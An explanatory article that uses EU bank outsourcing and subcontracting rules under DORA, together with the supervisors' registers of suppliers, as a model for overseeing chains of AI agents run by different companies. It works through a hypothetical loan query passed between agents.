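# What bank outsourcing rules can teach about overseeing AI agents from several companies

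## Why compare external AI agents with a bank's suppliers?

Outsourcing means paying another company to do work that a firm would otherwise do itself. Banks do a lot of it. A bank may hire one company to print and post its account statements and another to answer its telephones. Those companies have suppliers too. The printer may keep the address files on a hosting company's servers and hand the envelopes to a courier. The hosting company and the courier are subcontractors, meaning companies that provide part of a service to the bank's direct supplier. The bank chose the printer, but it may never have heard of the hosting company that holds its customers' names and addresses.

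EU financial regulators have spent years writing rules for banks that rely on outside suppliers. Banks must keep a record of their suppliers, set conditions on subcontracting, and hold contractual rights to end an arrangement, with a plan for leaving that does not interrupt the service. These rules are now relevant outside banking because firms hand work to AI agents run by other companies, and those agents can pass parts of it to agents run by still other companies. In their autumn 2026 risk update, the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) listed both external dependencies and emerging technologies among the key vulnerabilities of the financial system, according to the European Banking Authority's *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies, cyber threats and private credit* (2026). The ESAs are the EU's three financial authorities, for banking (EBA), insurance and pensions (EIOPA),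 and securities markets (ESMA).

### The work moves and the responsibility stays

Under all of these rules, a firm may outsource work but remains responsible for it. The main law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), deals with technology risk in finance. Its official text is EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). DORA applies to "financial entities", which include banks, insurers, payment companies and other regulated firms. Under Article 28, those that use ICT services (digital or data services from a supplier) to run their business "shall, at all times, remain fully responsible" for their duties under DORA and the rest of financial services law, according to the copy of the article in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*.

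DORA also closes several possible loopholes. The firm's board bears ultimate responsibility for technology risk, and its members must keep their own knowledge of that risk up to date, so they cannot leave the subject to the IT department. A firm may outsource checks of its compliance with the risk rules, but it remains fully responsible for those checks. A supplier in the same corporate group comes under the same framework as an outside supplier. Even when EU authorities examine a big supplier themselves, the bank keeps its full duty to monitor that supplier.

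A bank remains responsible for work it outsources because the borrower's contract is with the bank, and the bank is the company the supervisor authorised. If responsibility passed to the supplier along with the work, a bank could escape a legal duty by signing a services contract, and the duty would fall to a company that no financial supervisor had vetted.

Being responsible for a supplier's work doesn't give a firm control over it, though, and the legislators knew this. In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open the act on EUR-Lex, they noted that financial firms often struggled to negotiate terms that fitted their regulatory duties. Firms also had trouble enforcing the access and audit rights already in their contracts. Many contracts lacked the safeguards a firm would need to monitor subcontracting, so it couldn't assess the risks. Part of the trouble is that technology suppliers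 sell standard services to all sorts of clients, not just banks. DORA tries to narrow this gap between what a firm is responsible for and what it can inspect or change. The gap also exists when software that makes decisions does the supplier's work.

### How an AI agent hands on a task

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps, using tools to do things such as send messages, call software or make payments. It is built around a model, a trained program that takes in text and generates text in response. The company that runs the agent gives the model instructions and connects it to databases and other software. The model reads the task and chooses an action, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses the next action. This loop continues until the agent completes the task or stops without completing it.

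One of an agent's tools can be another company's agent. The first agent sends a request over the network and waits. The second agent treats the request as its own task and works through its own steps, which may include calling a third agent. It usually returns the answer without the steps. An ordinary database query runs the same procedure every time and returns fields that both sides agreed on beforehand, whereas an agent works out a new procedure for each request. An agent's operator may have fixed which other agents it can call, or may let it choose from a directory when it needs help.

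An external agent is an AI agent run by a company other than the firm relying on its work. An agent chain is a sequence in which one company's agent passes part of a task to another company's agent. The relying firm is the firm at the head of the chain, and the work is done for its customers or its own purposes.

### One loan query and four companies

Suppose a bank pays a servicing company to handle borrowers' questions, and the servicing company uses an AI agent to answer them. A borrower asks whether she can pause her payments for two months. The agent opens her loan record, finds that it needs information about her other debts, and requests it from a credit-data company's agent. This second agent searches its sources, decides which debts are hers and sends back a short summary. It uses an AI developer's model, which runs on a cloud company's computers. The servicing company's agent reads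 the summary and tells the borrower that she does not qualify.

Suppose the second agent mistook her for someone with the same name. She will complain to the bank, the relying firm, which owes her a proper answer but has a contract with only one of the four companies involved.

| Company | What it supplies | Contract with the bank for this work | What the bank can see | What the bank can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
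| Servicing company | The agent that answers borrowers | Yes | Queries, replies, and any logs that the contract obliges the company to share | Access to the loan records, and the whole arrangement on the contract's terms |
| Credit-data company | The agent that summarises debts | No | The summary, if the servicing company keeps it and shares it | Nothing directly; it can tell the servicing company to stop calling that agent |
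| AI developer | The model behind the second agent | No | Perhaps the model's name, and a change of version only if someone passes the news up | Nothing directly |
| Cloud company | The computers on which the model runs | No | Perhaps the company's name | Nothing directly |

The bank may well have separate contracts with the same companies for other work, such as renting storage from the cloud company or buying credit reports from the credit-data company. Those contracts would probably not entitle it to find out what happened to this borrower's query. The bank could also have a weakness it doesn't know about, because one failure at the cloud company might take down its own systems and its borrowers' help service at once, and its contract with the servicing company might not mention that risk.

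Stopping an agent is a less precise remedy than it appears in the table. The bank can immediately cut off the servicing company's agent from its loan records, but every borrower then loses the service because of a fault in one link. Cutting off the agent also does not retrieve the borrower's details, because the credit-data company, the developer and the cloud company may already hold copies.

How strictly the rules apply to such an arrangement depends largely on whether it supports a critical or important function, roughly an activity whose failure would seriously harm the firm's performance, soundness or legal compliance. A one-day outage in answering loan queries might not meet that test. But the definition on EUR-Lex also covers "defective" performance that would materially impair a firm's compliance with financial services law. An agent's work could therefore qualify even if the agent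 never goes offline, for example if it wrongly refuses payment relief to thousands of borrowers over several months.

### Where the likeness holds and where it gives way

In both the loan query and the printed statements, another company does the work, some of that work depends on companies that the bank did not choose and may not know about, and the bank is still responsible for the result. The banks' experience is therefore worth studying for any firm that relies on external agents. The comparison is weak in one important respect, because legislators wrote the rules for services under contract, not for software that chooses its own helpers. A purchasing department normally knows a supplier's name before the work begins and has weeks or months to investigate it. DORA is designed for roughly that pace. It requires firms to review their classification of functions, systems and dependencies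 at least once a year, and to update their inventories periodically and after any major change. An agent that can pick its helpers could bring a company into the chain mid-conversation and drop it before replying. The loan example is an easier case, since the servicing company chose the credit-data company in advance and could have told the bank.

### The rules from 2019 to 2026

In April 2019 the three ESAs jointly advised the EU to write a law on digital resilience specifically for finance. The EBA issued its guidelines on outsourcing the same year. According to the law firm Linklaters' *EBA to extend its outsourcing guidelines to cover all third party risks*, they applied where a firm arranges for a third party to perform a function that it would otherwise perform itself. The guidelines led firms to review and amend their supplier contracts. ESMA issued guidelines on outsourcing to the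 cloud in 2021. Supervisors and firms must make every effort to comply with such guidelines, but they do not have the force of a regulation.

The legislators behind DORA thought this patchwork did too little about the danger that much of the financial sector might depend on the same few technology suppliers. They also thought national rules did not give supervisors the mandates and tools to find out which firms depended on which suppliers. Earlier law had tended to require firms to hold capital against technology failures, with fewer rules on how to detect, contain and recover from them.

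The EU adopted DORA on 14 December 2022, and it has applied since 17 January 2025. The official summary, EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*, describes its aim as making firms able to withstand, respond to and recover from technology disruptions. The act lists twenty types of financial entity, from banks and insurers to crypto-asset firms and crowdfunding platforms. According to its recitals, the sector has about 22,000 entities. Some very small ones are exempt, and others have lighter duties. The old guidelines covered only outsourcing, but DORA covers ICT services generally and defines them so broadly that the main exclusion is the traditional analogue telephone. Its definition of third-party risk expressly includes risk from a supplier's subcontractors. How far down the chain a bank must look is a harder question, which the detailed rules on subcontracting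 address.

DORA overlapped with the 2019 guidelines, which covered both technology and other services. The EBA proposed a replacement in July 2025. The European Banking Authority's *The EBA launches consultation on its draft Guidelines on third-party risk management* (2025) described guidelines for non-ICT services that would follow DORA's pattern as closely as possible, from the first risk assessment to termination. The final version, EBA/GL/2026/09, came out on 18 September 2026. Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) explains that it applies to banks, payment and electronic money institutions and many investment firms, and covers nearly all of their third-party arrangements outside ICT, not just outsourcing. Exceptions include statutory audits, market information services, global payment networks and immaterial services.

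When Morrison Foerster wrote on 1 October 2026, the EBA had not set a date for the new guidelines to take effect. The 2019 guidelines remain in force until they do. Firms will have two further years to bring existing arrangements for critical or important functions into line. The law firm also expects difficulty with services that mix technology and other work, which are becoming more common. A loan-servicing company with staff, a telephone line and an AI agent provides such a service, and the bank will have to decide whether the technology is enough to make DORA apply alongside the guidelines.

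### Who supervises whom

Every financial entity under DORA has a supervisor, called its "competent authority". For most firms this is a national body, but the European Central Bank directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. The ESAs mainly write standards and guidelines and leave day-to-day supervision to those authorities.

DORA gave the ESAs one new job that involves dealing with suppliers directly. They can designate an ICT supplier as a critical provider, and one of the three ESAs then becomes its Lead Overseer, with power to investigate it, inspect it and issue recommendations. The competent authorities follow up on those recommendations with the banks that use the supplier, and can require the banks to take further measures. In its summary of the act, the European Parliament (2022) gave cloud platforms and data analytics services as examples of the suppliers legislators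 had in mind.

In the loan example, the bank has a supervisor, and the cloud company may have a Lead Overseer if its role in finance is large enough. The servicing company, the credit-data company and the AI developer have no EU overseer under DORA unless the ESAs designate them. A supervisor that wants to know how an agent confused two borrowers will start by asking the bank.

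## How far down a chain of subcontractors must a bank look?

The rules don't limit how many links down the chain a bank must look. If a technology service supports a critical or important function, the bank is expected to identify every subcontractor in the chain behind it and to watch most closely those whose failure would damage the service. The duties are much lighter for other technology services.

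The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025) contains DORA's detailed rules on subcontracting. A delegated regulation is a law in which the Commission, the EU's executive, adds detail to an act that the legislators have already passed. This one entered into force on 22 July 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532 supplementing DORA* (2025). DORA had applied since January, so banks went without these rules for the first six months. The Commission and the ESAs spent part of that time settling how much the regulation should include about monitoring the chain.

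### The DORA articles behind it

Three articles of DORA support the regulation. Article 28 makes the bank responsible for outsourced work and requires it to keep a register of its suppliers. Under Article 29, before signing a contract, the bank must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the contract would add to the bank's dependence on a company it already uses heavily. Regulators call this concentration risk. If the contract allows subcontracting, the bank must also weigh the benefits against the risks, especially where a subcontractor is outside the EU.

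When a service supports a critical or important function, Article 29 also requires the bank to assess whether a long or complex chain of subcontractors could prevent it from fully monitoring the work, or prevent its supervisor from supervising the bank. DORA sets no maximum length, but a bank that concludes it cannot monitor a chain will find it hard to justify the contract to its supervisor.

Article 30 requires the contract to state whether the supplier may subcontract a service that supports a critical or important function and, if so, on what conditions. The article also required the ESAs to draft more detailed rules on what a bank must "determine and assess" when such services are subcontracted. The Commission and the ESAs later disagreed about how much those words covered.

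How much work this involves depends on the firm and the service. Article 1 of the delegated regulation requires firms to take account of their size and risk profile. It also lists factors that make a chain more or less risky, including its length, the kind of data subcontractors receive, where they store it, and whether any authority supervises them. A firm must also consider whether subcontracting would make the service harder to move to another supplier.

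### What the bank checks before it signs

Before it signs the contract, the bank must decide whether the supplier may subcontract the service. If it allows subcontracting, it may sign only if it has assessed that all ten conditions in Article 3 are met.

The conditions require the supplier to be able to choose and assess its subcontractors competently, identify all those that support the critical function, and tell the bank who they are. It also needs enough staff, money and expertise to monitor them. The subcontractors' contracts must allow the bank to meet its own legal duties and must give the bank and the authorities the same rights of access and inspection that the main supplier gives them.

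The bank must also check that it has enough expertise and resources of its own to monitor the risks of the subcontracted service. Hiring a supplier that is good at monitoring isn't enough. The bank then assesses what would happen if a subcontractor failed, what risks come with the subcontractors' locations, how concentrated its suppliers are, and whether anything would obstruct an audit.

A supplier may do much of the investigating. In the recitals, the European Commission allowed either the supplier or the bank to assess a potential subcontractor's finances, staff, security and internal controls. The bank is still responsible for any mistakes, and subcontractors in its own corporate group are not exempt.

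The bank must repeat part of this exercise periodically, taking account of changes in its business, new technology threats and geopolitical risks. It must review its own capacity to monitor and its assessments of failure, location, concentration and audit obstacles, but it isn't expressly required to check again whether the supplier can identify all its subcontractors. A supplier that could identify all four of its subcontractors in its first year might be unable to identify all forty in its third, and the bank would have to find this out through the reports that the contract requires.

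### What goes into the contract

Article 4 requires the contract to state which services the supplier may subcontract and under what conditions. The supplier must accept responsibility for its subcontractors' work, monitor them and report to the bank. It must also assess the risks of where its subcontractors and their parent companies are located. Where relevant, the contract must specify where subcontractors store or process data.

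Several clauses require the supplier to include terms on security standards, contingency plans, service levels and reporting in its contracts with subcontractors. The supplier must also keep the service running "throughout the chain of subcontractors" if one of them fails to meet its obligations. For an ordinary hosting service, this might mean having a second data centre ready.

Many banks had contracts that predated the regulation, which sets no fixed date for amending them. Banks must make the changes as soon as possible and document a planned timeline. A bank in the middle of a five-year contract therefore has to reopen it, even though the supplier may have no commercial reason to agree.

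### Notice, objection and the right to leave

After the contract is signed, the supplier will want to change its subcontractors from time to time. Article 5 sets out what happens when a change is "material":

1. The supplier tells the bank about the intended change early enough for the bank to assess it.
2. The bank considers how the change would affect its risks, and whether the supplier could still meet its obligations.
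3. If the risk is more than the bank is willing to bear, the bank must object before the notice period ends and request modifications.
4. The supplier may go ahead only once the bank has approved, or once the period has ended without an objection.

The contract sets the notice period, which must be "reasonable". A bank that doesn't object is treated as consenting, so if it receives hundreds of notices and reads only half, it also accepts the ones it hasn't read.

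Article 6 lets the bank write three grounds for termination into the contract. The bank can terminate if the supplier makes a material change despite the bank's objection, makes one without approval before the notice period ends, or subcontracts a service that the contract doesn't explicitly allow it to. DORA itself provides further grounds. The recitals to the delegated regulation say a bank should be able to terminate whenever its assessment shows that a change exceeds its risk tolerance, whereas Article 6 requires the supplier to have gone ahead first.

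On paper, the bank has something close to a veto over a change of subcontractor. That power is much weaker against a supplier that runs one shared service for thousands of customers, because the supplier is unlikely to keep the old subcontractor for a single bank. The bank may have to either accept the change or leave, and leaving requires a workable exit plan.

### The article that the Commission removed

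The draft regulation that the ESAs sent the Commission on 17 July 2024 said more about the chain than the final version does. Its Article 5 would have required firms to monitor technology risks from subcontractors, particularly those that "effectively underpin" services for critical or important functions, according to Dillon Eustace's *The European Commission rejects the RTS on subcontracting under DORA*. Where appropriate, firms could have relied on the supplier's information to do this monitoring.

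The Commission rejected the draft on 21 January 2025, four days after DORA began to apply. DORA required the ESAs to write rules on the conditions for subcontracting, and the Commission considered that this did not give them the power to make rules on monitoring the chain afterwards. It said it would adopt the draft once the ESAs had removed Article 5 and the related recital, according to Katten's *European Commission Rejects Draft DORA RTS On Sub-contracting* (2025).

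The ESAs could do little to resist the Commission's changes. They had six weeks, until 4 March, to resubmit the draft, and PwC Legal noted that the Commission could otherwise adopt the rules with its own amendments or reject them again. In an opinion adopted by their boards on 3 March and published four days later, the European Supervisory Authorities (2025) accepted that the Commission's changes would bring the draft fully within their mandate, and proposed no others. The Commission adopted the shorter text on 24 March.

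The ESAs' opinion pointed out that banks must still assess long and complex chains under Article 29 of DORA, and record certain subcontractors under the rules on the register of information. The regulation itself still serves part of the removed article's purpose. It requires the supplier to be able to identify all the relevant subcontractors, and the bank to have the resources to monitor the risks of subcontracted services. Its recitals call it "essential" to identify the overall chain, and say that firms should focus "continuously" on the subcontractors that effectively underpin the service. Recitals help courts and supervisors interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves.

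This therefore makes less practical difference than the word "rejected" suggests. Supervisors have no separate article on monitoring the chain to cite, but banks also lost the sentence that expressly allowed them to rely on what the supplier told them. A bank may still use its supplier's information, but the only text left in the regulation on this point is the warning that relying on the supplier's risk assessment does not reduce the bank's responsibility.

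### How a duty passes from contract to contract

The regulation places its duties on banks and other financial entities, and none directly on a servicing company or an AI developer. Duties can reach those companies only through contracts.

The bank's contract with the servicing company gives the bank a right to inspect and requires the company to obtain the same right for the bank from its subcontractors. The servicing company writes that right into its contract with the credit-data company. For the right to reach the AI developer, the credit-data company must in turn write it into its contract with the developer. Each contract therefore needs two clauses, one granting the right and one obliging the company to obtain it from the next company down. If any company leaves out the second clause, the right extends no further, and the contracts further down may not mention the bank.

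Enforcement usually follows the same chain of contracts. Suppose the developer fails to report a security breach. The bank has no contract with the developer, so it complains to the servicing company. The servicing company makes a claim against the credit-data company, which makes one against the developer. The right of inspection is meant to be an exception, since the subcontractor has to grant it directly to the bank.

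This arrangement depends on every company agreeing to the terms, and some won't. Banks have struggled to negotiate them even with their direct suppliers, and the credit-data company may be in a worse position. It could be one of many thousands of customers that buy access to a model on standard terms, and the developer has little reason to let a bank it has never dealt with inspect its premises. The regulation has no exception for a subcontractor that refuses. The bank can ask the servicing company to find a different subcontractor, forbid it to subcontract that part of the work, or take the work back and do it in-house. If the bank signs anyway, it breaches the regulation, even though the regulation doesn't bind its supplier.

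A supplier with many bank customers has more reason to cooperate, because one standard set of terms costs less than fifty separate negotiations. Morrison Foerster advised companies that serve regulated firms to expect requests for information and contract amendments, and suggested that those with many such customers streamline their processes. This incentive is stronger for a company that specialises in loan servicing than for a developer that earns most of its money outside finance.

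Notice periods also shrink as news passes along the chain. Suppose the bank needs 30 days to assess a change, and the servicing company and the credit-data company each take five days to pass on the notice. The AI developer must then announce the change at least 40 days ahead. If it gives only the 14 days' notice promised in its standard terms, the bank will hear about the change four days before it happens. The servicing company can't keep a promise of 30 days' notice to the bank unless someone in the chain can delay the change by staying on the old version.

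### Services outside DORA

According to Morrison Foerster, the EBA's new guidelines for non-ICT services (EBA/GL/2026/09) broadly keep the structure of the 2019 guidelines and set expectations for contract terms on subcontracting and audit rights. They therefore cover similar subjects to the delegated regulation, though guidelines have less legal force.

Both sets of rules can apply when a non-technological service depends on technology further down the chain. If the service supports a critical or important function, the bank should record in its register any ICT subcontractors that effectively underpin the service. Suppose the servicing company's employees answered borrowers' questions and used an AI system to look up debts. The bank's contract with the servicing company might fall under the guidelines, but the AI system's provider could still belong in the register.

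The EBA's *Draft Consultation Paper on the Guidelines on Sound Management of Third-Party Risk* (2025) warned firms against becoming an "empty shell" by handing over so much work that they no longer deserve their licence. It also told firms to take particular care with suppliers outside the EU, where professional secrecy, access to information and data protection may be harder to ensure.

The Irish banking federation, BPFI (2025), objected that the EBA's draft guidelines covered all third-party arrangements without a clear threshold of materiality. It wanted the EBA to limit the guidelines to arrangements that materially affect a firm's operational risk and resilience, and the subcontracting requirements to material subcontractors. This would reduce the burden on firms, which under the draft might have to investigate even subcontractors with trivial roles, such as a company that waters a supplier's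 plants.

The final guidelines keep their broad scope, but they leave out immaterial services and concentrate on critical or important functions. Under them, firms should add to the register only the ICT subcontractors that effectively underpin a service.

A bank can't tell which subcontractors are material until it knows who they are. The hosting company used by the firm that prints account statements looks minor until the bank learns that it holds every customer's address. The federation is right that banks have limited time, and that checking trivial subcontractors leaves less of it for serious ones. The approach in the recitals to the delegated regulation is sensible: firms first identify the whole chain for a critical function, then concentrate on the parts that matter. The first step can be quick, as long as the supplier keeps a proper list.

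### Who would approve the credit-data company's agent?

In the loan query from the previous section, a borrower asked to pause her payments, and the servicing company's agent consulted a credit-data company's agent. Suppose that the bank has classified handling payment-relief requests as a critical or important function, and that DORA covers the services involved.

Before signing with the servicing company, the bank would have had to decide whether to let that company subcontract the checking of debts. The servicing company would then have investigated the credit-data company and told the bank its name, along with the names of the AI developer and the cloud company. The bank would have assessed all three before agreeing. If the servicing company added the credit-data company later, it would have to notify the bank and wait. In either case, the bank gives its approval through its contract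 with the servicing company, so the credit-data company doesn't apply to the bank and may never have contact with it.

This approval concerns the company and its service. The regulation does not require the bank to approve the credit-data company's agent as software, or to test whether the agent can tell apart two borrowers with the same name. A careful bank would want such a test, and Article 3 gives it some basis for demanding one, since the supplier must be able to assess its subcontractors' operational abilities. But a bank could approve the credit-data company after finding its accounts, security certificates and audit terms satisfactory, even if the company's agent mixes up borrowers.

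Changes are harder to classify because the regulation doesn't define a "material change". But it requires the bank to assess how a change affects its own risks and the supplier's ability to meet its obligations, and a contract could use those two effects as a test. The table applies that test to five possible changes in the loan chain.

| Change | New company in the chain? | Probable treatment |
|---|---|---|
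| The credit-data company's agent begins to call a fraud-checking company's agent | Yes | New subcontracting, so the bank needs notice and the chance to object |
| The credit-data company switches to another developer's model | Yes | The same |
| The same developer releases a new version of its model | No | Uncertain; material if it could alter how the agent matches people to debts |
| The credit-data company's agent gets a tool for searching more of the company's own records | No | Probably minor, unless the tool exposes new kinds of personal data |
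| The servicing company's agent gets a tool for changing repayment dates | No | A change to the main service, so the bank needs a separate clause in its own contract |

The new model version is the most awkward case, because the names, contracts and locations all stay the same and a procurement department might see nothing to report. Yet the new version could misread a borrower's records that the old one read correctly. Treating every version as material would be safer, but the bank might then receive so many notices that it stopped reading them. A better contract would require the credit-data company to test each new version on a fixed set of cases, including borrowers who share a name, and to notify the bank if the results got worse or if the developer had changed what the model could do.

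The last row shows a gap in the procedure. Article 5 covers changes to subcontracting, so it doesn't apply when an agent that could previously only read loan records becomes able to alter them. The agent is then far more dangerous, but no subcontractor has changed. The bank would have to control that risk through its contract with the servicing company and the permissions on its loan system.

### Approving a list of helpers

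So far the servicing company's agent has had only one credit-data company to call. Suppose instead that three agents work on a query in turn and each may choose among ten suppliers, which makes 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible chains. If the bank approved a list of ten suppliers for each agent, it would have 30 entries to vet instead of 1,000 chains to approve separately.

If each assessment takes two working days, one person could vet the 30 entries in about three months, but the 1,000 chains would take more than eight years. The difference grows quickly as suppliers or agents are added. If one agent gains an eleventh supplier, the bank has one more entry to vet but 100 more possible chains. If instead a fourth agent joins with ten suppliers of its own, there are 40 entries and 10,000 chains.

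Approval by list seems to fit the regulation. The contract has to specify which services the supplier may subcontract and on what conditions, and the supplier has to identify its subcontractors, which it can do with a list of named companies. The bank would receive notice of each addition to the list, and the agents could choose among the approved companies without further notice. Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already allows something similar. A company that handles personal data for a customer may bring in another company under a "general" written authorisation, as long as it tells the customer about additions and replacements so that the customer can object.

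Approving a class of helpers is riskier. The bank might agree that an agent may call any company in the EU with a particular security certificate. This would suit an agent that searches a directory for help, but the bank would not know the companies' names in advance. The servicing company might not know them either, though it must be able to identify all the relevant subcontractors. If an agent found a new company in the morning and used it that afternoon, the bank would have no time to be notified or to object. For critical functions, the bank could use such criteria to decide which companies may apply to join the list, and still require a person to add each name.

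A weakness of lists is that two suppliers that are acceptable separately may work badly together. For example, one might send dates with the day first and the next might read them with the month first. The bank could ask for tests of each hand-over between neighbouring suppliers. Three lists of ten would give 200 pairs to test, 100 between the first and second lists and 100 between the second and third. That is more work than vetting 30 entries, but software could run most of the tests.

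Shared dependencies are easier to miss. Suppose six of the ten suppliers on each list run their agents on the same cloud company's computers. A bank reading the lists would see that 60% of its approved suppliers depend on that company. But a chain avoids the company only if all three agents choose one of the other four suppliers, which is true of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 of the 1,000 possible chains. The other 936 would stop working if the cloud company failed. The assessment of concentration risk under Article 29 should therefore count chains as well as suppliers, even though the bank approves only the suppliers.

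## What do the registers of suppliers record, and how accurate are they?

To count the approved chains that run through one cloud company, a bank needs a record of which suppliers use that company. Under DORA, that information belongs in the register of information, a structured record of ICT supply contracts that every financial entity must keep and report to its supervisor. The bank should use the register to manage its risks, and the supervisor uses it to check on the bank. The ESAs combine registers from across the EU to see which suppliers the financial sector depends on most.

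Supervisors run automated checks on the registers, and a few have published how many registers pass. These checks mostly test whether a bank has filled in the form properly, which is much easier to verify than whether it has named the right companies.

### Fifteen linked tables

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) sets standard templates for the register. The templates consist of fifteen tables, including one for contracts, one for suppliers and one for the bank's functions. Four kinds of code, known as keys, link the tables: the contract's reference number, the identifiers of the companies, a code for the function and a code for the type of ICT service. If contract LN-204 appears in both the contracts table and the supply-chain table, a computer can match the rows and find the companies in its supply chain. If the key is mistyped in either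 table, the computer can't match the rows, even if all the names are right.

Company names don't identify suppliers reliably, because one bank may write a supplier's full legal name and another its brand. The register therefore requires an official identifier, either the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code based on an international standard, or the European Unique Identifier (EUID), which covers companies in the EU. A supplier from outside the EU must have an LEI. The bank also has to make sure, through its direct supplier, that every subcontractor in the register has one of these identifiers.

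The bank names and numbers its own functions, so two banks may describe the same activity differently. For each function, the bank states whether the activity is critical or important, how many hours it could take to recover, and how serious discontinuing it would be. The contract entries cover the end date, the notice periods, the governing law, where the supplier keeps data, and how heavily the function relies on the service.

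Another table covers leaving a supplier whose service supports a critical or important function. The bank grades the supplier on a four-step scale from "easily substitutable" to "not substitutable". It also records how hard it would be to bring the work back in-house, whether it has identified an alternative supplier, and when someone last audited the service. The supplier's own certificates and internal audit reports don't count as audits. If there has never been an audit, the bank enters 31 December 9999.

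The bank answers only yes or no on whether it has an exit plan, so a plan that staff rehearsed last month gets the same answer as one that nobody has opened for three years. The instructions for this table mention subcontractors only for cases where the suppliers above them belong to the bank's own corporate group. The bank in the loan example would have to grade how hard the servicing company is to replace, but probably not the AI developer further down the chain, which might be harder to replace.

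### Which subcontractors can the bank leave out?

A bank must list every direct ICT supplier in its register, however minor the service. It generally has to list subcontractors only if they effectively underpin a service that supports a critical or important function. Under the regulation, this means that disruption to the subcontractor would impair the service's security or continuity. The bank can therefore leave out most subcontractors for less important services and minor subcontractors for important ones. The register also excludes suppliers of non-ICT services, such as the courier that delivers the bank's account statements.

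Suppliers inside the bank's own group are an exception. If one of them subcontracts its ICT service, the bank must list at least the first outside company, even when the function it supports isn't critical. Otherwise a bank could buy everything through an IT subsidiary and fill its register with companies from its own group.

A test based on disruption suits an AI agent less well than a hosting company, whose main risk is an outage. Suppose the servicing company's agent can still answer borrowers from the loan record alone when the credit-data company's agent is offline. The bank could argue that losing the credit-data company would not interrupt the service, and leave it out of the register. But a borrower could still lose payment relief because of a wrong summary from that company. A careful bank would list the company anyway, and the regulation allows it to add any further information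 that helps it manage risk.

### The loan query as rows in the register

Suppose again that the bank has classified payment-relief requests as a critical function and that DORA covers the whole chain. Suppose too that the AI developer itself rents the cloud company's computers. The supply-chain table would look roughly like this, with identifiers in place of the company names.

| Contract | Type of service | Supplier | Rank | Company it supplies |
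|---|---|---|---|---|
| LN-204 | S19 | Servicing company | 1 | Left blank |
| LN-204 | S19 | Credit-data company | 2 | Servicing company |
| LN-204 | S19 | AI developer | 3 | Credit-data company |
| LN-204 | S19 | Cloud company | 4 | AI developer |

The rank is the supplier's position in the chain. The direct supplier always has rank 1, and the number rises with distance from the bank. The last column links each subcontractor to the company that uses its service, so a reader can rebuild the chain from the bottom up.

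S19 is the code for software that a supplier runs in the cloud. The regulation lists nineteen types of ICT service, none specific to AI. The bank must give every company in a chain the same type as the service at the top, so the cloud company appears under S19 here. If the bank rented computers from that company directly, it would use a different code. Nothing in the four rows shows that an agent does any of the work, which model it uses or what it can change.

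The registers also omit the terms between suppliers and their subcontractors. Banks enter a reference number for their own contract with an outside supplier, but under the instructions they must not enter one for that supplier's contracts with its subcontractors. The rows would look the same whether or not the credit-data company had obtained a right to inspect the AI developer.

The format handles choice among approved suppliers fairly well. Suppose the three lists of ten suppliers from the earlier example sit below the servicing company. Each supplier gets a separate row for every company it might serve, so the bank needs one row for the servicing company, ten for the first list and 100 for each of the other two. Those 211 rows cover all 1,000 possible chains. The bank could keep such a table with software, though probably not by hand.

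### The 2024 trial

Before reporting became compulsory, the ESAs invited firms to submit trial registers. The 1,039 financial entities that took part came from every EU country and included most of the types of firm that DORA covers (ESAs, 2024). The ESAs ran 116 data-quality checks on 947 registers, and only 6.5%, or about 62, passed them all. Half of the rest failed fewer than five checks (ESMA, 2024).

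The trial was voluntary, and the ESAs had asked only for firms' best efforts. A register also had to pass all 116 checks to pass the trial. If it had a 97.7% chance of passing each check, and the checks were independent, it would pass them all only about 6.5% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, but the calculation shows how a register could fail the trial and still be mostly in order. This explanation doesn't apply to the half of failing registers, roughly 440, that failed five or more checks.

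Linklaters' *EU says good quality DORA registers are within reach* reported that 86% of the errors in the registers concerned missing mandatory information. Invalid identifiers for firms and suppliers were also common. A bank can fix some gaps in minutes by copying a date from a contract, but to add a subcontractor's missing identifier, it may first have to find out who the subcontractor is.

### The compulsory collections

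The first compulsory submission of registers, in spring 2025, did not go smoothly. Luxembourg's supervisor kept its portal open until 31 May, a month longer than planned, so that firms could send corrections, according to the CSSF's *DORA* (2025). In the same notice, the CSSF told firms that the ESAs had updated some of the rules for checking the data.

The templates also contained mistakes. In September 2025, after the first collection, the European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2025) fixed several wrong column references. One column heading had referred to the currency of an "amount" in another column, but that column recorded whether the supplier was a company or an individual.

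There seems to be no published EU-wide acceptance rate for registers in 2025 or 2026. The best available figures come from the Dutch markets authority (AFM), which supervises investment firms and fund managers, among others. Its *DORA-update 7* (2026) reports that the EBA accepted 40% of registers from AFM-supervised firms in 2025 and 94% in 2026.

The rise is large, but the two collections worked differently. In 2025 Dutch firms filled in a spreadsheet and the AFM converted it to the required format, while in 2026 they had to submit the final format themselves. The AFM also set up its system to pass registers to the EBA and fetch the feedback automatically, so firms could resubmit as often as needed. The AFM attributes part of the improvement to experience, and notes that many firms hired outside companies to help with the conversion and the entries. Reaching 94% after repeated attempts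 is a good sign for the reporting process, but the rate does not measure how many registers were right the first time.

Luxembourg's supervisor, the CSSF, said at an industry event in November 2025 that data quality had to improve significantly, according to *One year into DORA* (2025) by the country's banking association, ABBL. Common faults included missing mandatory fields, inconsistent codes and broken links between tables. The CSSF's *DORA* (2026) announced that the same checks would apply to more fields for 2026, so the CSSF might reject a register of a kind it had accepted a year earlier. In Germany, a register counts as properly filed only once it has passed the ESAs' validation rules, according to the fund industry association BVI's *Information Einreichungsperiode Informationsregister 2026*.

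### A valid entry can still be wrong or out of date

Automated checks are good at finding an empty field, an impossible date or a contract number that appears in one table but not in another, but they can't establish whether an entry is true. If the bank enters the AI developer's valid identifier when the credit-data company actually uses a competitor's model, every key matches and the register passes. Someone would have to ask the credit-data company to discover the mistake. The acceptance rates are therefore weak evidence that the entries are true. The AFM seems to accept this. Its *DORA update* (2026), a news item announcing the 94% figure, told firms to keep watching the quality of the underlying data.

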